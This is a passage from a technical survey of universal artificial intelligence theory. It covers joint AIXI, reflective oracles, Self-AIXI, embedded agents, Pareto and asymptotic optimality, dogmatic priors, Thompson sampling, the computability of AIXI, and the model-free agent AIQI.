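In their test case, the agent outputs 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action. AIXI's mixture gives this copying environment some positive weight w. Since the copying environment predicts every percept with certainty, the mixture never gives the whole sequence of observed percepts a probability below w. The probability it gives each new percept must therefore approach 1, whatever actions the agent takes.

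Joint AIXI's mixture has no such protection. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some infinite sequences of actions, the combined probability that ξ^U gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. On these sequences, ξ^U repeatedly gives the correct percept a probability at least some fixed amount below 1, so the agent never fully learns that the percept copies the action. If that probability were at most 0.9 on 100 occasions, for example, the combined probability would be below 0.00003.

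The failure arises because a hypothesis about the joint history has to predict the actions as well as the percepts, and the copying rule predicts only the percepts. If the actions follow no computable pattern, a hypothesis that predicts the percepts perfectly can still lose weight because it predicts the actions poorly. The proof carries over an earlier result by Lattimore and colleagues about repeated bits, and normalisation helps here too. Wyeth and Hutter show that under the normalised mixture, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 for every sequence of actions in every deterministic environment that belongs to AIXI's class and never stops.

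The harmful action sequences come from an imagined adversary, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself. Such a sequence can't be computable, but that doesn't rule it out, because joint AIXI's choices needn't be computable either. Nobody has proved whether the positive result extends to stochastic environments, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does. The positive result also gives no rate of learning, whereas Solomonoff's theorem bounds the total error. Both results concern predictions, so they don't determine how much reward joint AIXI would earn.

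Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise mixture that keeps the hypotheses about joint histories but updates their weights only on how well they predict percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's, so it would learn the copying rule whatever actions the agent takes. The mixture includes both causal and evidential hypotheses but updates all their weights by the causal standard.

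### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI is difficult because AIXI is too hard to compute to appear in its own mixture of environments. Adding more powerful environments to the mixture doesn't solve this by itself, because an agent that plans with them is even harder to compute. Exact self-prediction also seems contradictory, since a program could obtain a prediction of its next action and then do the opposite.

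A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in some cases. Programs can query this idealised device about whether program T outputs the symbol α with a probability above some number p. It returns yes if the probability is above p, no if it is below, and possibly a random answer if the two are equal. Suppose T has two possible outputs, queries whether it will output α with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle returns yes half the time, T outputs α with a probability of exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. When a program may never produce an output, the oracle also distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs.

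*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that one such oracle is limit computable, which means that a program can produce successive guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities. The oracle can't be used to decide whether a program halts, because its random answers don't reveal the necessary information.

Reflective AIXI lets the agent and its environments use the same oracle. The agent's best response is then no harder to compute than the environments, so the agent's mixture can include environments that contain other agents like itself. This drops the assumption that the agent is harder to compute than every environment it considers. The other four assumptions remain, including unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach's main limitation, though they call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated.

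Reflective oracles also help with games in which each player has to reason about the others' reasoning. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show that suitable players learn to play close to a best response to each other in any computable game, even if they start without knowing its rules or that they have opponents. For any tolerance, the probability that every player is within that tolerance of a best response tends to 1. These players depart from AIXI's rule by exploring more. They repeatedly draw an environment at random according to its weight and follow the best policy for it for a while.

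The result requires all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, but more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself. Different oracles can also fill in the missing probabilities differently, and none is clearly the right choice.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, drop the idea that an agent is free to set all its future actions. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over policies, which it updates by watching what it does. It takes the action

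a_t ∈ argmax_a V_ξ^ζ(h_{<t} a)

Self-AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected return, assuming that it will then behave as ζ, its model of its own behaviour, predicts. It uses this prediction instead of searching through all future plans. In experiments, computable approximations of Self-AIXI did better than those of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

Self-AIXI still assumes the two channels and unlimited computation. It also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the environment.

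Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class it mixes over. The second is that it is "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on how it would fare after actions it doesn't take. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that contains the policy. Wyeth criticises the second assumption as close to assuming the conclusion, using the example of an agent on an island.

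The agent wants to reach a second island and could easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. Self-AIXI jumps in only if it assigns a probability above 1/2 to choosing to swim once it is in the water. If its initial probability is lower, it stays on land and never gets evidence of how it would behave in the water. AIXI jumps in because it plans the swim as part of the same decision.

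Kim and Lee remove the condition by making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability. They still assume that the policy is in its class, and they prove only that the agent comes within some margin of the optimum. The size of that margin depends on how often the agent explores. The random actions also sometimes drown the islander. The guarantee still holds when this happens, because it is relative to the best the agent could still achieve from its current situation.

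Wyeth combines Self-AIXI's one-step choice with a joint distribution and a reflective oracle. In the radioactive room, the resulting agent can learn that it drops things half the time and take this into account before entering. With the oracle, starting with joint rather than separate beliefs makes little difference, because each kind of mixture gives every history at least a constant fraction of the other's probability. An agent of either kind can therefore learn whether it is part of its environment. Wyeth also tried to prove that such an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't usually take.

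### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies joint prediction to groups of learning agents. Its agents hold beliefs about universes instead of environments. A universe is a single hypothesis that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, including the behaviour of any other agents. This drops both the assumption that actions are free inputs and Self-AIXI's separation between beliefs about itself and beliefs about the world. Reflective oracles ensure that the agents' hypotheses include the universe they are actually in, so the agent is no longer too complex for its own hypotheses to describe. The framework still divides history into actions and percepts and still assumes unlimited computation.

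The prior favours simple hypotheses, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same program can serve for both. The prior therefore favours universes in which the agent's behaviour carries information about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this mutual information is always positive under their universal prior. They mention AI systems built from the same base model as a practical example of similar agents.

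As in the table for the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent with such beliefs may cooperate because its own cooperation is evidence that similar agents will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response according to its own beliefs. The policy may not be close to a best response in fact, because an agent can remain wrong about the results of actions it never takes. Whether this cooperation is rational also depends on whether one accepts evidential reasoning, which causal decision theorists reject.

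### Agents computed by their environment

Orseau and Ring go furthest and drop all five assumptions. In their model, the environment stores the agent's program, can rewrite it and carries out its computations. The designer chooses only the initial program π_1, up to a fixed length, and the value of what follows is

V(π_{<t}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) · [γ_t u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})]

where π_t is the content of the agent's memory at step t, ρ gives the probability of each next content, and u is a utility function. The formula has no maximum over actions, since after the first step everything the agent does is part of what the environment does.

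One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells with a "heart", a pattern that yields a utility of 1 as long as it survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that keeps it intact longest. An anvil poses no special difficulty in this model, because destroying the agent is an ordinary event in the grid. But the model contains so little structure that they doubt whether it is a useful theory of intelligence.

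## What the expected-return policy guarantees and whether it can be computed

If we grant the separation of agent and environment, AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, since no policy has a higher expected return under the universal mixture ξ. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI earns the most on average across environments, weighted by its prior, but not in every environment. An agent with a foolish prior is also Bayes-optimal under that prior. A stronger guarantee needs a standard of optimality that doesn't refer to the prior, and researchers have proposed several.

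### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least as high an expected return in every environment of the class and a higher one in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. The mixture gives every environment positive weight, so a policy that was never worse than AIXI and sometimes better would have a higher weighted average return. No such policy exists, because AIXI's average is already the highest possible.

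*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the criterion excludes nothing. If a policy ρ beats a policy π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. A "buddy environment" reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. Policy ρ does worse than π there, so it doesn't dominate π. Such an environment exists for every policy that beats π somewhere, so no policy dominates π.

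The buddy environment depends on only one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if π isn't. It is also very small, so the standard still fails if the class is restricted to environments with finitely many hidden states.

### Self-optimising policies

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every one of them, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero as the history grows. Hutter also showed in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too.

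The argument uses the linearity of a policy's value. Write π* for the Bayes-optimal policy and π̃ for the self-optimising one. Since π* has the highest value under the mixture,

Σ_ν w(ν | h) [V_ν*(h) − V_ν^{π*}(h)] ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) [V_ν*(h) − V_ν^{π̃}(h)]

The right side shrinks to zero with experience. Every term on the left is nonnegative, so the gap of π* in the true environment μ is at most the right side divided by w(μ | h). With probability 1, the weight w(μ | h) stays above some positive number, so the gap also shrinks to zero.

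This guarantee holds only for classes of environments for which a self-optimising policy exists. The ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to any state, are one such class if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. No self-optimising policy exists for the class of all computable environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI itself.

### A prior that makes AIXI follow any policy

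Leike and Hutter's other result concerns the choice of universal machine, which fixes the prior. They show that a bad choice can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π, however pointless. The construction adds one environment, ν, to an ordinary universal mixture ξ. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. From the first departure on, every reward is 0. The new belief is

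ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

This is still a universal mixture, since every computable environment keeps some weight through ξ.

If ε = 0.1, the two parts start with weights of 0.5 and 0.05, or 10/11 and 1/11 after rescaling. While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same percepts, so these weights don't change. If following π is worth 0.4, the agent has no reason to depart from it, because a departure is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, which gives an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent therefore keeps following π unless the value of π falls to about 0.1. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

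One example is a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the policy π gets only every third bit right, an AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets only a third right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The result also undermines the intelligence measure that Legg and Hutter built on the same mixture, which scores a policy by its value under ξ before any interaction. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same machine as the measure, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if it uses a different one. For any chosen margin, there is also a machine for which the policy "do nothing" scores within that margin of the maximum.

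Such machines are unnatural, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. With ε = 0.1, every environment keeps at least a twentieth of its old weight, a difference of less than five bits, and a simple policy such as "do nothing" takes few bits to build in. One could require that an acceptable machine and some reference machine each simulate the other with a short program, but Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. Markus Müller had earlier looked for a natural distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that the distribution he wanted doesn't exist.

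For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter also build a machine that uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. These bits are uniformly random, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. All policies therefore have the same expected return, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss because even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps.

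### When a test is not worth the risk

A dogmatic prior is an extreme case of a problem that any Bayes-optimal agent can have. In the earlier two-button example, button A pays 0.4 at every step and button B may pay 1. Add a third possibility, that pressing B once drops the agent into a trap where every reward is 0. Let p be the weight of "B pays", d the weight of "B is a trap" and w the weight of "B is merely worthless". With geometric discounting, trying B once and then acting on the result changes the agent's value by

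0.6p − 0.4(1 − γ)w − 0.4d

compared with pressing A for ever. If B pays, the agent gains 0.6 per step from then on. If B is worthless, it loses 0.4 at one step, which counts for less the more patient the agent is. If B is a trap, it loses 0.4 at every step, and the factor 1 − γ is absent.

| Weight of "B pays" | Weight of "B is a trap" | AIXI tries B if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.985 |
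| 1% | 0.5% | 0.990 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.995 |
| 1% | 1.5% or more | never |

A patient agent loses little from a wasted test, but patience does not reduce the loss from a trap. Once the trap is 1.5 times as likely as the prize, no discount rate makes the test worthwhile. Under the dogmatic prior, the trap is at least ten times as likely as any prize.

If the trap closes slowly, a more patient agent can even be less willing to test B. Suppose B is certain to pay 1 at the first step, and then pays 0 forever with probability q or 1 forever otherwise. Pressing B is worth 1 − γq. With q = 10/11, that is 0.55 for γ = 0.5 and 0.18 for γ = 0.9, while A is worth 0.4 either way. The agent therefore presses B only if γ is below about 0.66. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a constant horizon of one step succeeds at predicting sequences, because it counts only the next reward and later punishment can't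 deter it.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI can fail to achieve the best long-run value even when its prior wasn't chosen to make it fail. As it follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, but it may never learn the value of actions it has stopped taking.

Agents that keep testing have a different problem. Two environments each have a corridor where the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step. A tunnel leads off the corridor and takes 8 steps to walk through, during which the agent receives no reward and can't turn back. In the first environment, the tunnel always leads back to the corridor. In the second, it does so until some step T, and after that it leads to a room where the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

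A deterministic policy enters the tunnel of the first environment either infinitely often or finitely often:

- If it enters infinitely often, its value at each entrance is at most 0.95^8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33, when it could have had 0.5 by staying. The gap of 0.17 keeps coming back.
- If it enters finitely often, choose T later than its last visit. In the second environment the agent then sees the same percepts, never enters again and earns 0.5, although walking through the tunnel would be worth 0.66. The gap is 0.16 and never closes.

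Both environments are computable, since T is just a number, so every deterministic policy fails in one of them. Lattimore and Hutter proved a sharper version in 2011. According to Kim and Lee, their theorem implies that for any ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, eventually stays within ε of the optimal value at every step in every computable environment. A policy that did so would be called strongly asymptotically ε-optimal.

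A weaker standard requires only that the average gap over all steps so far shrink to zero. An agent can meet it by exploring forever, but less and less often. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails to meet even this standard. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets it for every choice of universal machine, because it adds phases of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent.

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting. The agent has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and relies on its prior, and it then explores too little to correct any bias in that prior.

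### What Thompson sampling secures

Randomizing is another way to solve the corridor problem. An agent that enters the tunnel with 1% probability at each step is certain to find the room eventually, if there is one. In the environment without a room, its value in the corridor is always about 0.47, a gap of only 0.03, because it never commits in advance to a test that would lose it a lot of reward.

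Thompson sampling randomises over hypotheses instead of actions. The agent draws an environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight, follows the best policy for that environment for about one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the two-button example without a trap, if "B pays" has a weight of 1% and γ = 0.95, AIXI never presses B, because it would do so only if the weight were above 3.2%. A Thompson sampling agent draws "B pays" once in 100 draws on average, and then presses B.

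Leike proved that the value of Thompson sampling converges in mean to the optimal value in every environment of the class, including stochastic ones. This means that the gap, averaged over possible histories, shrinks to zero. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, meaning that the total reward it loses, compared with following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than the number of steps. Both results hold even with a poor prior, as long as it gives the true environment some weight.

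Thompson sampling can be reckless. If B might be a trap, the agent still presses it as soon as it draws "B pays", even if it considers the trap ten times as likely. Falling into the trap doesn't violate the first guarantee, because nothing better than 0 is available afterwards and the agent's value is therefore optimal from then on. Leike and Hutter raise the same objection to weak asymptotic optimality, and add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful. I find the objection persuasive, because a guarantee that an agent can satisfy by ruining itself is not clearly better than Bayes-optimality, which at least requires the agent to weigh the danger. The regret result is more useful, but it assumes there are no traps.

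### Degrees of uncomputability

No program computes AIXI's choices, whichever universal machine defines it. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. If such a program existed, some environment μ could run it, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the program does, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the first departure. AIXI would never depart, so it would receive only zero rewards, and the value it expects would fall towards 0. But μ is one of AIXI's own hypotheses, with some weight w_μ, so departing has an expected value of at least w_μ. Once the value AIXI expects fell below w_μ, departing would be the better choice, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI always acts as the program does.

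Some uncomputable problems are much harder than others, and mathematicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy. The levels that matter here are these:

- Level 1 (Δ₁) contains what an ordinary program can compute. It stops and gives the answer, to any precision requested.
- Level 2 (Δ₂) contains what is limit computable. A program can keep revising its guess so that the guesses converge to the right answer, though nobody can tell from them how close they are. Whether a given program ever halts is a question of this kind: guess "no", and switch to "yes" if it halts.
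- Level 3 (Δ₃) contains what would be limit computable for a machine that could also look up whether any ordinary program halts. Whether a program halts on every possible input is an example.
- Level 4 (Δ₄) adds a further device of this sort, which answers halting questions about the machines of the level below.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be no higher than level 2, because above that level an ordinary computer can't approach the ideal even with unlimited time. The table gives the upper limits they establish, so an agent may be easier to compute than its listed level suggests.

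| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU, which knows a computable environment that never stops | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with the recursive value | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with the iterative value and a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with the iterative value and an endless life | 4 | 3 |

### Why ties are hard and near-ties are not

In every row, settling for nearly optimal actions lowers the level by one, because it avoids the problem of ties. Suppose a program produces ever better estimates of two actions' values. If the values differ, the estimates eventually separate and the program's choice settles. If the values are equal, either action would be fine, but the estimates may keep switching order forever, and a program that waits to confirm the tie will never choose.

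An agent that accepts a small loss can avoid comparing the exact values of its actions. Leike and Hutter replace each action's value with a nearby point on a finite grid of fractions. Comparing an unknown value with a fixed fraction is easier than comparing two unknown values, so the guesses about which grid points are close enough eventually stop changing. The agent then compares grid points and breaks ties using a fixed order of actions.

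If the agent accepts a nearly optimal action at every step, the small losses accumulate. With γ = 0.95, giving up 0.001 of value at each choice can reduce total value by up to 0.02, so the tolerance for a single choice has to be smaller than the loss the designer will accept overall. The tolerance can also shrink over time at any computable rate, which makes the agent's value converge to AIXI's.

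### Recursive and iterative values

The recursive value function counts every reward received before the percepts stop, while the older iterative one counts only rewards from histories that continue forever. If the agent's lifetime is infinite, this difference shifts the computability result by one level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 per step, but each further percept arrives only if a given program halts on the next input in a list. If the program halts on every input, β's rewards continue forever. Otherwise, the percepts stop at the first input on which the program never halts.

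The iterative value of β is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, even if the percepts stop only after a billion steps. To choose correctly, the agent has to determine whether the program halts on every input, which is a level 3 question. Allowing a small error in the value doesn't help, because the two values differ by 1. Leike and Hutter use an environment like this, with a large weight in a specially chosen mixture, to show that for some universal machines even a nearly optimal iterative AIXI is not limit computable.

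The recursive value changes gradually. With γ = 0.95, an agent that has confirmed 100 steps of β knows that β is worth at least 0.994, and later steps can add at most 0.006. Each newly confirmed step can only raise the estimate. In the iterative formula, looking further ahead can lower the estimate by revealing that the percepts stop, while running the programs for longer can raise it.

A fixed lifetime removes the second difficulty because there is a last step, so the iterative value requires an extra level only when the lifetime is infinite.

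Limit computability is a weak guarantee because it puts no bound on the time required. Even for planning in a known environment, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy exceeds a given value when the environment has hidden states and the horizon is infinite. But limit computability does make approximating recursive AIXI a well-defined project, in which more computing eventually brings the agent as close as one likes.

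### Values that can be approximated from below

Wyeth and Hutter proved in 2025 when a program can approximate the value from below, using estimates that never fall. Such estimates are easier to work with than ones that may move either way. The theorem covers any continuous, non-negative utility that a program can approximate from below, if missing probability counts as ignorance and the agent assumes the worst continuation. A program can then approximate a policy's value from below whenever it can do the same for the policy's history distribution, and the optimal value whenever it can do the same for the environment's probabilities. When no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the recursive value equals this worst-case value, so the theorem covers standard AIXI's value at the start of its life.

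The sign of the rewards matters because a program can approximate the probabilities only from below. The recursive value is a sum of terms γ_k × r_k × probability, so a better estimate of a probability raises the sum when r_k is positive and lowers it when r_k is negative. If all rewards are zero or negative, a program can therefore approximate the value from above but typically not from below. With mixed signs, the estimates can move both ways. Under the worst-case reading, a designer can avoid this by adding a constant to all rewards, but under the death reading that shift can change which policy is best.

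Wyeth and Hutter note that the new property doesn't move the nearly optimal version of AIXI to a lower level, because that version needs only limit-computable values. The property does help to prove that the computable AIXItl converges to AIXI, though how well it converges depends on the strength of its proof system. The property usually disappears when the agent updates on a history, because updating divides by a probability that can be approximated only from below. But a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later with probability 1, so the agent can keep maximising the quantity before division.

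### A universal agent without a model of its environment

Kim and Lee's 2026 model-free agent, AIQI, predicts its own returns instead of percepts. Given a history and an action, each of its hypotheses assigns probabilities to the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. A Bayesian mixture over these hypotheses gives each action's expected return.

The return from step t isn't complete until H steps have passed, so the agent can't add it to its record right away. To handle this delay, Kim and Lee rotate through N separate predictors, with N at least H. Each predictor handles every N-th step, so the return from its last step is known by its next turn.

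It has been proved that for any ε above 0, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. This means that, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the best available in the true environment. AIXI can't match this for small ε. AIQI's value under the mixture ξ also ends up within ε of AIXI's, so it becomes nearly Bayes-optimal. If several such agents play together, each eventually plays within ε of a best response to the others.

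The proof depends on AIQI's occasional random actions. If AIQI explores with probability τ and has |A| actions, any particular sequence of k actions has probability at least (τ/|A|)^k. Predictions that become accurate on the agent's actual path must therefore also become accurate on the paths it could have taken, including the optimal one, so the proof needs no separate assumption about untried actions.

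The required settings make this guarantee far from practical. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires a random action at most once in 10,000 steps, returns rounded to at least 10,000 levels, H = 917 and N of at least 1,307. The optimal path may involve about 390 consecutive actions that AIQI takes only by chance. With two actions, the bound in the proof takes effect only after prediction errors fall below 10^−1600. AIQI may do well much sooner, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

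The guarantee also requires the hypotheses to include the true probabilities of AIQI's returns, which depend on what AIQI itself does. Reflective oracles can provide such a class of hypotheses, but they require idealised computation. As with Thompson sampling, the guarantee still holds if a random action leads AIQI into a trap.

By Hutter's theorem, a Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI succeeds after taking over from a different policy whenever its class of environments allows some policy to. AIQI lacks this property. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, the agent acts in short episodes, each with a reward at the end. The reward is 1 for choosing action 1 throughout, 0 for starting with action 1 and then switching, and, say, 0.3 for starting with any other action. The earlier policy often started with action 1 but continued with it in only 15% of those episodes. AIQI has learned that starting with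 action 1 returns 0.15 on average, so it starts with something else. An agent that models the environment can work out from the same history that choosing action 1 throughout earns 1.

The proofs cover geometric discounting and any other weights for which the ratio γ_{t+1}/γ_t eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1. This condition keeps the effective horizon bounded, so a single H is enough for the agent's whole life. With the quadratic weights 1/(t(t+1)), the ratio is t/(t+2), which approaches 1, and the horizon outgrows every H. AIQI's guarantee therefore excludes the growing horizons that Hutter recommends and that AIXI's guarantee for ergodic MDPs requires.
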